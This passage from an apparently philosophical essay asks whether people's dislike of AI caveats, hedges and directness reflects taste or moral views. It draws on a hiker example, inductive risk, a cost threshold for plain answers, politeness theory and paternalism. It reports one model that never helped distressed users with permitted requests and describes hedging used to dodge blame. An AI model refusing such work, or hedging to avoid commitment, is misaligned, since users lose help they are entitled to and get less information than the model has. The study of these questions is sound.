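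Directness fits the premise less well. Benton and van Elswyk note that "frankly" marks a statement as direct without changing how committed the speaker is to it. Moving an assistant's recommendation from the last line of a response to the first also changes only the delivery, but making a recommendation instead of listing options and leaving the choice open changes what the assistant says.

Some researchers already classify such phrases by what they do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people may become disempowered when they use AI models, categorizes what the assistant does. Recommending a doctor or admitting uncertainty counts as "epistemic humility", telling the user that the decision is ultimately theirs counts as preserving autonomy, and saying "I'm not comfortable being the one to decide this for you" counts as setting a boundary. Ghate and colleagues instead treat words such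 as "might" and "possibly" as markers of a confidence style. Hedging words were over twenty times as frequent in their low-confidence answers as in their high-confidence ones. An answer that began "I can't know for certain" could count as humility in the first study and as a style setting in the second.

In *The Status of Style* (1975), the philosopher Nelson Goodman challenged the usual contrast between subject as what someone says and style as how they say it. Buildings, abstract paintings and most music, he objects, have styles but do not literally say anything. Even in writing, he argues, some notable features of style belong to the matter and not the manner, and what a work does in one respect may be part of how it does something else. The suggestion of a guide, for example, is both one of the things the answer recommends and part of how the answer treats the hiker. Goodman does not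 conclude that style is an empty notion, and he adds that some differences in ways of writing are not differences in style. His argument supports the narrower point that calling a feature stylistic does not show that it leaves the substance unchanged.

Many hedges don't change what a response claims, and the first premise has to make an exception for them. A model may write "it may be worth noting" before every fact, and a reader who dislikes the phrase is only asking for cleaner prose. Benton and van Elswyk supply a way to find such phrases. They observe that "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did" sounds odd, because the speaker withdraws the hedge as soon as they have made it. "The crest might be the better line; indeed, I know it is" sounds odd for the same reason, which shows that "might" weakened the claim. "It may be worth noting that February days are short;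 indeed, I know they are" sounds merely wordy, and an editor could delete the opening phrase without changing what the assistant stands behind.

### Disagreement over what an assistant should do

People who agree about what a caveat does may still disagree about whether the hiker should get one. They may differ over a hiker's right to take risks or how far to plan for the worst case. Some think an assistant should be surer of its facts when an error could kill (the problem of inductive risk). Others object to the suggestion to hire a guide as mildly paternalistic, though they would accept it from a friend.

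There is some evidence that people have such reasons even for preferences about tone. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) asked 22 participants about an AI system that refuses to help with creative writing. The study counted a refusal as accepted if the writer was willing to reflect on whether to use AI or other resources, instead of ignoring the refusal or switching to another system. Acceptance was a matter of degree, and it depended partly on tone, figurative language and how personally the system addressed the writer. When participants justified their preferences about wording, they cited beliefs about writing or expectations about the AI's role. An expectation about a role, such as "it isn't the assistant's place to say that", is not always a moral view, but it is a different kind of reason from disliking how a response sounds. A sample of 22 people is too small to show how common such reasons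 are.

Disagreements about caveats can also be factual. Two people who value autonomy equally may still disagree because only one thinks assistants often get avalanche conditions wrong, or because only one thinks warnings change people's behaviour. New evidence could settle these disagreements, which are about neither taste nor values. They make it harder to sort preferences by feature, because "dislikes caveats" may reflect a taste, a moral view or a belief about how reliable the model is.

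### How many people choose for moral reasons

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. People may dislike caveats only because they take time to read. Participants in preference studies do complain about length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) has a separate category for requests for shorter responses, which it identifies from phrases such as "too long", "wordy" and "rambling". The category also includes complaints that an answer gave more detail than the person needed or asked for. Such a complaint could come from someone short of time or from someone who thinks the assistant overstepped.

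Moral reasons may also be rare. Yao and colleagues took PRISM conversations about values or controversial topics and used a language model to classify the reasons participants wrote for their preferences. Only 11.4 percent of the comments mentioned agreement with the participant's values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness and 29.5 percent factual accuracy. (A comment could mention several reasons.) The researchers also measured how much the chosen and rejected answers differed in the values they expressed. Values came up in 5.7 percent of comments in the quarter of pairs with the most similar values, 15.5 percent in the next quarter, 13.9 percent in the third, and 10.4 percent in the quarter with the largest differences. If moral reasons drove most choices, the share should have kept rising.

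These figures count against any claim that most preferences have a hidden moral basis, but they are a poorer guide to views about how an assistant should treat people. A participant who wrote "it answered my question without lecturing me" gave a reason that might concern autonomy, but a classifier could easily label it as helpfulness. People also leave out reasons that seem obvious to them, and the comments explain a choice between whole answers, not a reaction to one caveat.

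The premise holds as long as some people choose for moral reasons, and it would be surprising if nobody did. How much this matters depends on how many do. If one in a hundred people who dislike caveats has a moral reason, a developer might accept being wrong about that person's preference when the assistant is giving out recipes. If one in three does, the developer can't infer much about the kind of preference from the dislike alone. The proportion can't be deduced from the argument and has to come from surveys and ratings.

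### What a recorded choice leaves out

According to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), reward models and similar methods record "the what of a choice, not the why". *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models infer about the why. The researchers invented users whose choices always combined a value with a surface trait. For example, a user might repeatedly choose a formal AI agent that avoids harm over an informal one that is fair. A model saw 5, 20 or 40 such choices and then had to predict the user's choice with the traits swapped, in this case between an informal agent that avoids harm and a formal one that is fair.

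The earlier choices fit both explanations equally well, so a model with no preference between them would follow the value half the time. The nine models tested did so only 30 percent of the time on average, and otherwise followed the surface trait. Instructions to follow the deeper value raised the rate somewhat, but it stayed below half. In one of the paper's examples, a patient keeps choosing doctors who explain the options carefully, and all of them happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that learned the surface trait instead of the value would recommend family doctors whether or not they explained the options.

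The experiment is limited because its options were short descriptions of AI agents, not answers to a question, and because the models worked from examples in a prompt instead of training on them. A reward model might rely less on surface features, but it would still have to infer the reason for a preference from incomplete evidence.

The fourth premise is about preference data as developers usually collect them. It would become false if developers routinely recorded people's reasons as well.

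### Whether a blurred boundary matters

A defender of the partition could accept all of this and reply that a distinction can be real even if its boundary is blurred. Noon and midnight are different, even though nobody can name the minute when dusk becomes night. Ashkinaze and colleagues offer some support for this reply. They define deep values as things people want to want on reflection, such as loyalty, and shallow preferences as things people simply want, such as one accent over another. A dispute about justice usually involves a sense that somebody is wrong, but two people can prefer different accents without either being wrong.

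The researchers gave 28 people these definitions with examples and asked them to rate pairs of options on a scale from shallow to deep. Excluding midpoint ratings, the raters agreed with the researchers' classification about 70 percent of the time. For the shallow preferences chosen for the benchmark, agreement was about 90 percent, partly because the researchers had asked a language model for morally neutral contrasts and then kept only those that raters placed on the shallow side on average. This process might have excluded a contrast such as "with or without safety warnings."

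The distinction is real, as the reply says, and the argument relies on it, since nobody could misclassify the hiker's preference if tastes and values were the same thing. But the comparison with dusk does not fit, because neither hiker is near the boundary. The one with the small screen clearly has a taste, and the one who objects to being steered clearly has a moral view. A developer sees the same row of data for both, so a sharper definition of "value" would not help the developer tell them apart.

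### Where the argument stops

The argument does not apply to every feature of an answer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives a MultiPref example in which a user asked for recipes for five blue cocktails. One answer began with the ingredients of a Blue Hawaiian. The other first remarked that blue cocktails are a fun way to add a vibrant touch. Two annotators preferred different answers, and the paper classifies their disagreement as stylistic. This seems right, because both answers give the recipes, and neither warns, withholds information or passes judgment.

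The choice between bullet points and paragraphs is an even clearer case. If an assistant turns its route description from a paragraph into a list, it makes the same claims with the same confidence and leaves the hiker equally free to ignore them. The first premise is false here, so the choice gives people little reason to disagree about autonomy or paternalism. Someone might still have a moral reason for preferring one format. For example, a teacher might think that lists encourage lazy reasoning. But a developer who treated the teacher's preference as a taste would do little harm.

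The contrast holds only if the list contains everything in the paragraph. A list often drops words such as "because" and "unless". "Follow the crest unless the wind is strong" may become "Follow the crest", which is a less cautious recommendation, and a climber who prefers the paragraph may want the condition back. The argument also doesn't rule out side effects of training. Warmth also looked like a harmless matter of tone, and Ibrahim and colleagues discovered its effect on accuracy only by training and testing models.

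### Four tests for a single preference

When someone says they dislike caveats, the four tests below can help show why. Each one changes the answer or the question to remove one possible explanation, then checks whether the dislike remains.

**One test is to keep the content fixed and vary the wording.** The assistant could give the hiker the same three warnings in a brisk tone and in a friendly one. If the hiker objects to only one version, the problem was the tone. The warnings must be equally strong in both versions, so "probably" may become "in all likelihood" but not "certainly". Some rewordings also change the content. For example, "You'll know this already, but check the bulletin" is more polite, but it also acknowledges the hiker's experience, which may be what the hiker wanted.

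One test is to remove the extra reading by folding the assistant's caveats into a single line marked "Safety notes", which the hiker can open or ignore. A hiker who only wanted less text should be content with this, so one who still objects has some other reason. If the hiker stops objecting, the reason is less clear, because a hiker who cares about autonomy may also be satisfied now that they can choose whether to open the notes. The test suits caveats and moral commentary better than refusals, which are often short already.

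**One test is whether the person wants the feature for others too.** People seldom mind if strangers have different tastes, but a view about how assistants should treat adults usually applies to other adults too. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes both kinds of statement. One respondent "would prefer politely written responses", and another wants AI to put human safety first. Some respondents gave general rules but added exceptions such as "Unless explicitly requested by the user". Such exceptions complicate the test, because a hiker who answers "let everyone choose for themselves" makes no demand about caveats but has a firm view about who should decide. A useful follow-up question is whether a beginner should also be able to switch the warnings off.

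One way to test whether a dislike of caveats encodes a value is to tell the person that the assistant knows their expertise. Experts may dislike caveats only because they have heard them before. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that preferences about detail and risk can shift with a user's expertise, urgency or emotional state. A novice who becomes an expert may stop wanting warnings without any change in values. The hiker could be told that the assistant had taken the twenty winters into account and still thought the warnings worth giving. A complaint about being mistaken for a beginner should then fade, but a complaint about being steered should remain and may grow, because the assistant now appears to doubt the judgment of someone it knows is experienced.

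The table shows how three hikers, all of whom chose the direct answer over the one with caveats, would be likely to respond.

| Test | Wants less to read | Already knows the warnings | Objects to being steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same warnings, friendlier wording | Still objects | Objects less if the wording acknowledges experience | Still objects |
| Caveats folded into one line | Content | Mostly content | May still object to the suggestion of a guide |
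| Should others get the caveats? | Has no strong view | Yes, if they are beginners | Not adults who haven't asked for them |
| The assistant knows about the twenty winters | Still objects to the length | May now find the warnings worth reading | Objects as much as before, or more |

No single row reliably separates all three hikers, but the rows together do. The hiker who wants less to read is the only one satisfied by folding but not by the assistant's knowledge. Only the hiker who objects to being steered is likely to oppose caveats on behalf of other people.

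Real people often have more than one reason for a dislike. Someone can be short of time and also resent advice about guides. The tests then show which reasons would be enough to sustain the dislike without the others. The results also depend on which questions the tester thinks to ask. *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that to find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher has to ask about choices such as truth against kindness, and must already understand integrity to know that these are the right choices. Similarly, a tester who thought of autonomy only as freedom from interference might ask whether the hiker wants the guide left out, but not whether the hiker would have wanted to know about a danger they had missed.

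## Hedging and directness

Suppose the hiker also asks whether the hut at the foot of the ridge is open in February, and the assistant's evidence makes it 90 percent likely. "Probably" describes that evidence accurately, while "yes" slightly overstates it. But two people who accept the 90 percent figure can still disagree about which answer is better without either being confused or fussy about wording.

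### Three uses of a hedge

If a hiker asks whether a hut is open and the assistant has found only last year's opening dates, "The hut is probably open" reports real uncertainty. If the assistant has found this winter's dates on the hut's own website and still writes that the hut "may be open", it is avoiding commitment. That protects it from blame if the hut is closed, but it tells the hiker less than it could have.

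An assistant that tells a hiker "It depends on you" leaves the decision to the hiker without necessarily weakening any claim about the world. It could be certain about the weather, the route and the hut and still let the hiker judge whether the climb is worth the danger. "It depends on the snow" sounds similar but is a claim about conditions, which a snow report would settle.

Readers can tell these hedges apart by asking what would make each one unnecessary. Better evidence would remove a hedge that reports uncertainty, but not one that avoids commitment, because there the assistant already had the evidence. "It depends on you" becomes unnecessary once the hiker has said how much risk they accept, and an assistant that keeps repeating it after that is also avoiding commitment.

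People who complain about hedging may therefore want different things. Someone who cares about making their own decisions may welcome "it depends on you" but resent the vague answer about the hut, because it withholds something they need. Someone who came for advice may feel the reverse. The low win rates of uncertain answers in preference data don't distinguish between these complaints.

### Direct about facts, direct in recommending

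An assistant can be direct about the facts without recommending anything: "The north side is solid ice in February, and a fall there would probably kill you. Whether to go is your decision." It can also make a firm recommendation while admitting doubt about the facts: "I don't know how much snow has fallen this week, so don't go."

A hiker who objects to being steered might want blunt facts without advice, while one with no time to weigh things up might want a direct recommendation. If a developer offers a single setting for confidence, turning it up will make both the facts and the advice sound firmer, so the hiker who wanted blunt facts also gets told what to do. Directness in recommending is more closely tied to autonomy and paternalism than directness about facts, which mostly raises the question of how sure a speaker should be before making a claim.

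### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science have argued about that question since the 1950s. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that ethical judgments are part of scientific reasoning. Most of his opponents already agreed that values influence which problems scientists study, but they said this happens before the science begins. Rudner based his argument on the fact that every scientist accepts or rejects hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. People would want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

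Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends the argument to earlier stages of research. Her example is studies that test dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, on laboratory animals. Some animals develop cancer without any dioxin, so researchers must decide how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals counts as an effect. A strict standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harms, and a lax one does the opposite. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors.

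Following the philosopher Carl Hempel, who introduced the term "inductive risk", Douglas holds that values are never evidence for a hypothesis. For example, the fact that cancer is bad does not make it more likely that dioxins cause it. People instead use values to decide how much evidence to require.

Assistants face the same trade-off. One that hedges more will make fewer confident mistakes, but more of its true answers will sound doubtful unless its knowledge also improves.

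### The threshold for a plain answer

A short calculation shows when a plain answer is better than a hedged one. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, C the cost of a confident error, and B the cost of withholding a true answer. Withholding here includes hedging so much that the reader can't rely on what the assistant has told them. The other two outcomes, a plain answer that is right and a hedged answer that is wrong, count as zero. Then:

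expected cost of answering plainly = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of hedging = p × B

The plain answer is better when (1 − p) × C is less than p × B. Adding p × C to both sides gives C < p × (C + B), so the assistant should answer plainly when

p > C / (C + B)

In the hut example, a confident error leaves the hiker outside a locked door on a winter night, while a needless hedge makes them carry a tent they won't use. Suppose two hikers both accept that the hut is 90 percent likely to be open, but one considers a night outside 4 times as bad as carrying the tent and the other 19 times as bad.

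| | Weighs the errors 4 to 1 | Weighs the errors 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 4/5 = 0.80 | 19/20 = 0.95 |
| Expected cost of a plain "yes" | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 |
| Expected cost of a hedge | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Better answer | "Yes, it's open." | "Probably, but I'm not certain." |

The hikers agree on the facts and may have the same taste in prose. They choose different answers because they weigh the two errors differently.

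Carrying a tent is harder for someone with a bad back, and a night outside is worse for someone without a winter sleeping bag, so a person's choice of the hedged answer may reflect their circumstances more than their values. Attitude to risk matters too. A hiker who gives extra weight to the worst outcome, as Buchak allows, would want the hedge at a lower cost ratio than the formula implies.

Some researchers have proposed similar rules for testing AI models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a language model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a co-author, and telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three wrong dates in three attempts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* partly blames leaderboards that count only correct answers, because a guess can earn points on them but "I don't know" cannot. In United Nations University's example of the proposed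 remedy, a model loses 3 points for a mistake, gains 1 for a correct answer and gets 0 for "I don't know". The model is told to answer only if it is more than 75 percent confident, which is the threshold the formula gives when C = 3 and B = 1.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies the penalty for a mistake across 15,000 questions. Half have answers, and the model should refuse the other half, for instance because they rest on a false premise. Language models compared the questions to estimate how bad an error on each would be, and people checked a selection. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2. On a question that has an answer, a model should respond when p is at least (L − 2) / (L + 1), the same threshold with C = L − 2 and B = 3. The model needs to be 67 percent sure if L is 8 and 92 percent sure if L is 38.

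Among the 20 models tested, those that answered more questions correctly were not always better at deciding when to answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 75 percent of the answerable questions right, compared with 62 percent for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Gemini refused 92 percent of the questions that called for a refusal, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 62 percent. Gemini scored higher overall, 0.82 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its advantage would probably be smaller in a test where fewer than half the questions called for refusal.

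Telling a model the penalty for errors is not always enough. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) found that telling six models the penalties improved their scores when the penalties were high but not when they were low. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that penalties stated in the prompt had little effect on leading models. Varying the penalty during training worked better and produced models with different levels of caution.

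UtilityBench gives each question a single rating for how serious a mistake would be. This suits Rudner's contrast between drugs and belt buckles, but not the case of the two hikers, who ask the same question and need different answers.

### Giving the probability instead

The assistant could simply tell both hikers that the hut is 90 percent likely to be open. One would leave the tent at home and the other would pack it, and the assistant wouldn't need to know anything about their values.

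Jeffrey made this proposal for science in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A physician wants to know whether to inoculate a child, and a veterinarian whether to inoculate a monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so any single verdict could be wrong for one of them. Applying the physician's stricter standard to both would be unfair to the veterinarian. Jeffrey proposed giving both the same probability that the batch is free of live virus and letting them decide for themselves.

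Later defenders of value-free science have extended the proposal to cases where nobody has a reliable probability. Scientists can give a range of possibilities, state which assumptions a result depends on, or admit ignorance. They can weaken a claim until it is as secure as "coal burns", at which point the risk of error no longer matters in practice. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has similar guidance for its authors, who may give a full probability distribution where the evidence supports one and otherwise say only that a process is poorly understood. Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* is a recent defence of Jeffrey's position.

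If the proposal worked for assistants, it would end many disagreements about hedging, because an assistant could give a number instead of "yes" or "probably".

Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that saying the probability is 90 percent means accepting another hypothesis, about the probability itself, which also requires enough evidence. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view. In practice, giving a number often reduces the problem without removing it. Each of the two hikers' decisions would be the same for any figure between 80 and 95 percent, so a small error would not harm them, but it could mislead a third hiker whose threshold is 89 percent.

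Weakening a claim until it is safe also makes it less useful. "It is possible that the hut is open" is almost certainly true, but it is nearly useless to a hiker packing a rucksack. The hiker bears that loss of usefulness, so the assistant has to weigh it against the risk of error when deciding how far to weaken the claim.

Douglas adds that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, and that researchers make risky choices long before they report a result. They decide which data are sound and which background assumptions to rely on, and the people who use the result never see those choices. An assistant that calculates a 90 percent chance may already have decided to trust a three-year-old forum post, and the hiker who weighs that figure can't see the decision.

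Stating a probability for every claim can also be impractical. Jeffrey himself noted that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without saying how probable they are. An answer about a winter climb may contain twenty claims, and a percentage on each would make it hard for a hiker to read. Someone has to choose which claims get one, and a sensible choice depends on which errors would be worst.

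Finally, a person who prefers the bare probability may be expressing a view about who should decide. Jeffrey allowed for two solutions to the vaccine problem. The scientist could give the physician and the veterinarian the same probability, or make a separate decision for each of them. Both solutions use the same evidence and could lead to the same action, but they differ in who judges how bad each possible error would be. A hiker who asks for the probability makes that judgment themselves, while one who says "just tell me whether to bring a tent" leaves it to the assistant.

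Not everyone who prefers percentages has a view about who should decide, since a statistician might just find them clearer. But a developer who gives everyone probabilities in order to stay neutral favours people who want to weigh the evidence themselves. People could therefore still disagree, under Jeffrey's proposal, about whether they want to make the decision, though this doesn't show that he was wrong about science.

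### What hedging does to readers

Jeffrey's proposal also depends on people using stated uncertainty well. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested how 304 people in the United States responded to different levels of confidence. Each participant rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, reading an AI answer after each rating and then adjusting the slider. A language model had written each answer in hedged, plain and emphatic versions, under instructions to keep the content the same.

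| Version of the answer | Typical wording | Average movement towards the AI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | "I'm not sure", "It is not clear" | 10.6 points |
| Plain | Neither hedges nor emphasis | 15.6 points |
| Emphatic | "Undoubtedly", "I am confident" | 13.2 points |

Plain answers were also more likely than hedged ones to make people change sides, but emphatic answers were not clearly more likely to do so than hedged ones.

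The AI's answers in the factual task were always correct, so the hedges made people less willing to believe something true, which is the loss B stands for in the threshold. The task couldn't show whether hedging would also have protected people from errors, because the AI gave no false answers. The researchers also added hedges regardless of how strong the evidence was, so participants had no reason to treat a hedged answer as less reliable than a plain one.

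Evidence about the benefits of hedging is mixed. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on incorrect AI suggestions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes another in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. Hedges help people avoid errors only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones and people notice the difference.

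How an assistant displays uncertainty also affects how people use its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that attached uncertainty to individual tokens (words or parts of words), to relations within the answer, or to the answer as a whole. Token uncertainty made people agree with the AI more often. Uncertainty about the whole answer made them less sure of their own final answers, and uncertainty about relations led them to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. Some people apparently relied on the AI's estimate of its own reliability instead of checking, whereas Jeffrey wanted listeners to make the decision themselves.

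The people whose ratings go into preference data may be influenced in the same way. In an early study, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked models to write in an assertive or a cautious tone. Annotators missed more factual errors in the assertive answers, and their ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with their ratings of overall quality. The models are long out of date, but the finding suggests that some people may choose the confident answer because they wrongly believe it is more accurate, rather than because of its style or their values. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to favour confidence, and so encode a tolerance for confident errors that none of these people have.

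### Direct advice and pressure

Recommendations raise a different problem, because people may resist even good advice if they feel it threatens their freedom. Psychologists call this reactance. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) studied it with 158 people in the United States. Participants imagined having a good reason to change their behaviour but planning to ignore it. In one scenario, they had high blood pressure and were about to order fast food. They told a chatbot their plan, and it tried to talk them out of it in one or two sentences.

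The researchers compared three styles of chatbot message. A direct message might begin "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese", and a polite one "I respect your choice, but have you considered...". In the third style, which they call verbal leakage, the chatbot appears to let its disapproval slip before correcting itself. Participants rated the messages on a seven-point scale.

| Average rating | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
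|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

Polite messages caused less anger, felt less threatening and seemed more persuasive than direct ones. The differences in anger and threat were medium to large by the usual standards. However, ratings of both were low for every style, so even the direct chatbot did not make most people angry. Some participants found the polite messages boring.

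The result links a preference about wording to autonomy, because the study measured threat by asking participants whether the message had tried to pressure or manipulate them. It doesn't show that bluntness alone caused the reaction, since the messages differed in what they did as well as in how they sounded. "You should not" gives an instruction, "have you considered" asks a question, and "I respect your choice" explicitly leaves the decision to the user.

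Cox and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that helps to separate the two. It compared direct requests, polite requests, and direct requests followed by a reminder that the person was free to refuse. People found the last kind the least threatening and complied with it more often. If that result applies to assistants, many people would accept a blunt recommendation as long as it clearly left the choice to them.

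The participants in the chatbot study also hadn't asked for advice. They had announced a plan and received a correction, whereas the hiker asked how to climb the ridge. "Take the crest" is less likely to feel like pressure to someone who has just asked which way to go. A developer who softened every recommendation because of this study would be applying a finding about unsolicited advice to people who had asked for it.

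### Politeness across cultures

The polite style in that experiment goes back to Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory. They proposed that people everywhere have two social needs, which they call face. Positive face is the wish for others' approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Requests, advice and criticism can threaten either one. How serious the threat is depends on the social distance between the speakers, the listener's power over the speaker, and how much of an imposition the act is in their culture. The greater the threat, the more likely a speaker is to soften the message, hint at it or leave it unsaid.

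On this theory, "you might want to take the crest" is polite because it protects the hiker's negative face. The hedge acknowledges the hiker's freedom to choose, not the assistant's uncertainty, so it is close to respect for autonomy.

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka objected that Brown and Levinson had mistaken an English-speaking norm for a universal one. English speakers often phrase requests and advice as questions, such as "Would you like to sit down?", and she connects this habit with the value their culture places on not interfering. In Polish, she argues, a host can show warmth by telling a guest to sit and eat, and a speaker can show sincerity by stating an opinion without softening it. Phrasing the invitation as a question may seem distant. Polish speakers who prefer the direct form are being respectful by their own standards, which give more weight to warmth and frankness.

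Brown and Levinson could reply that their theory already allows cultures to rank impositions differently, and that a warm command attends to the guest's positive face. That would explain why the command is acceptable, but directness would still be a threat that warmth has to outweigh. Wierzbicka argues that the speakers may not see any threat. On both accounts, a preference for direct or indirect wording can express a norm about how to treat people.

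Sometimes the wording is only a convention. Someone who says "Could you pass the salt?" is making an ordinary request, not a point of respecting the other person's freedom, and a translator could use whatever form is normal in the other language. Translation therefore gives a rough test of whether a preference is only about convention. If a bilingual hiker is happy with "you might take the crest" in English and "take the crest" in Polish, the preference is for normal usage in each language. If the hiker wants the assistant to avoid instructions in both languages, even where an instruction would be perfectly polite, they probably hold a view about the assistant's proper role. The test works for individuals, and it would be a mistake to assume the result from someone's nationality. The participants in the chatbot study were American, so their responses don't show how people elsewhere would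 respond to the same messages.

Readers who aren't used to polite hedging can also mistake it for doubt. An assistant that is certain the hiker should turn back at noon may write "you might want to turn back around noon" to avoid giving orders. A hiker used to plainer speech could take "might" to mean that the assistant isn't sure, and keep climbing. "Turn back at noon; the decision is yours" leaves the hiker just as free to choose and is harder to misread.

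## Caveats and warnings

A caveat adds a warning, a limit on what the assistant knows or is qualified to do, or a referral to someone else. Unlike a hedge, it doesn't weaken the main claim. Counts of caveats depend on which of these types researchers include. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to language models released between 2022 and early 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for the 2022 model to 0.97 percent for the 2025 models. They counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" as disclaimers, but not suggestions to see a doctor, so their result doesn't show how often the models still made referrals.

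A caveat can also work as a refusal when it replaces the answer. Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Capitulation*, had a distressed user ask three models for help with buying a luxury item, meeting someone famous or changing their body. All three nearly always cautioned that this wouldn't fix how the user felt. GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1 usually helped anyway, but Claude 4.6 never did.

### Whom a caveat serves

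When an assistant advises a hiker, "Check the avalanche bulletin" protects the hiker, and "Stay off the slope above the ski run, because you could bury someone" protects other people. "This is general information, not professional guidance" mainly protects the company that runs the assistant. One test for this last kind is whether the company would keep the caveat if nobody could sue or criticize the company.

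Many caveats serve more than one party. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed six people who used language models for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. One professional said that explaining a model's limits early "protects the person who created it and the person using it". Since January 2026, California law has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, according to *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). The referral is meant to help the user, and it also keeps the company within the law.

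Whether a caveat can be paternalistic depends on its purpose. Under Gerald Dworkin's definition, an act is paternalistic only if it is done solely because the actor believes it will benefit the person affected. A warning meant to protect skiers lower down the slope fails that condition, and so does a disclaimer meant to prevent a lawsuit. A user who resents the disclaimer has a different complaint, that they have to read it for somebody else's protection.

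### Theories of paternalism

Interfering with someone for their own good, without their consent, may still be justified, and philosophers disagree about when.

John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge who can't be warned in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he does and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Feinberg's soft paternalism lets others supply information or point out faulty reasoning when someone isn't acting fully voluntarily, but requires them to respect a voluntary choice. A soft paternalist would want the assistant to mention the avalanche danger once, in case the hiker hasn't thought of it, and then help. A hard paternalist might want it to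 keep trying to change the hiker's mind.

Weak paternalists would interfere only with people's mistakes about facts, while strong paternalists would also interfere with mistaken aims. "Fresh snow will slow you down more than you expect" corrects a factual mistake and helps a hiker who wants to be home before dark. "No summit is worth this risk" challenges the hiker's values. A researcher could code both sentences as caveats despite this difference.

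Seana Shiffrin holds instead that paternalism is wrong because the paternalist substitutes their own judgment for another person's on a matter that is that person's to decide. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2016) quotes her description of this as an "intrusion into and insult to" a person's range of agency. On this view, an act can be paternalistic without restricting anyone, for instance when someone withholds information for the other person's good.

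Cholbi develops the view with the example of a recovered alcoholic who wants her adult child not to drink. The mother might hide a friend's invitation to a bar if the child has already decided to abstain, or exaggerate the dangers of alcohol if the child hasn't decided. Cholbi considers the exaggeration worse because it interferes with the child's choice of aims, whereas hiding the invitation interferes only with how the child carries out an aim already chosen. By the same reasoning, an assistant that exaggerated the danger of the crest to put the hiker off would seriously wrong the hiker, even though the hiker could still go.

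### Whether a warning can be paternalistic

An accurate warning doesn't stop anyone from acting, and Dworkin argues that a label on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with a smoker's liberty or autonomy. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler call such nudges paternalistic when they aim at the chooser's good, but Dworkin replies that "benevolence" would describe them about as well. A warning also tends not to count as paternalistic on Shiffrin's account. As Cholbi explains, someone who offers reasons doesn't take over the other person's judgment, because that person is left to judge the reasons. An assistant that kept quiet about the avalanche danger to avoid discouraging the hiker would be closer to paternalism than one that mentioned it.

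Tsai (2014) makes the best case on the other side in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*. He argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of their judgment, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is theirs to decide. Timing and tone can affect whether it is paternalistic. For example, a person who piles up reasons while pressing for a quick decision leaves the other little room to think. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism broadly enough to cover such cases, counting interference with someone's decision-making as well as limits on their liberty. A hiker who mentions twenty winters of experience and then gets six basic warnings could object on these grounds.

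A developer might answer that the assistant has no opinion of the hiker and gives everyone the same warning, like a sign at the start of a trail. The comparison is fair for a first warning to a stranger, but weaker once the hiker has described their experience, because the assistant could take that into account and a sign couldn't. The warning might still be paternalistic even if nobody intended an insult, since Cholbi compares paternalism to cruelty, which can be accidental. Tsai's account, however, requires distrust as a motive, so anyone applying it to an assistant would probably have to look for that motive in the people who decided how it should behave.

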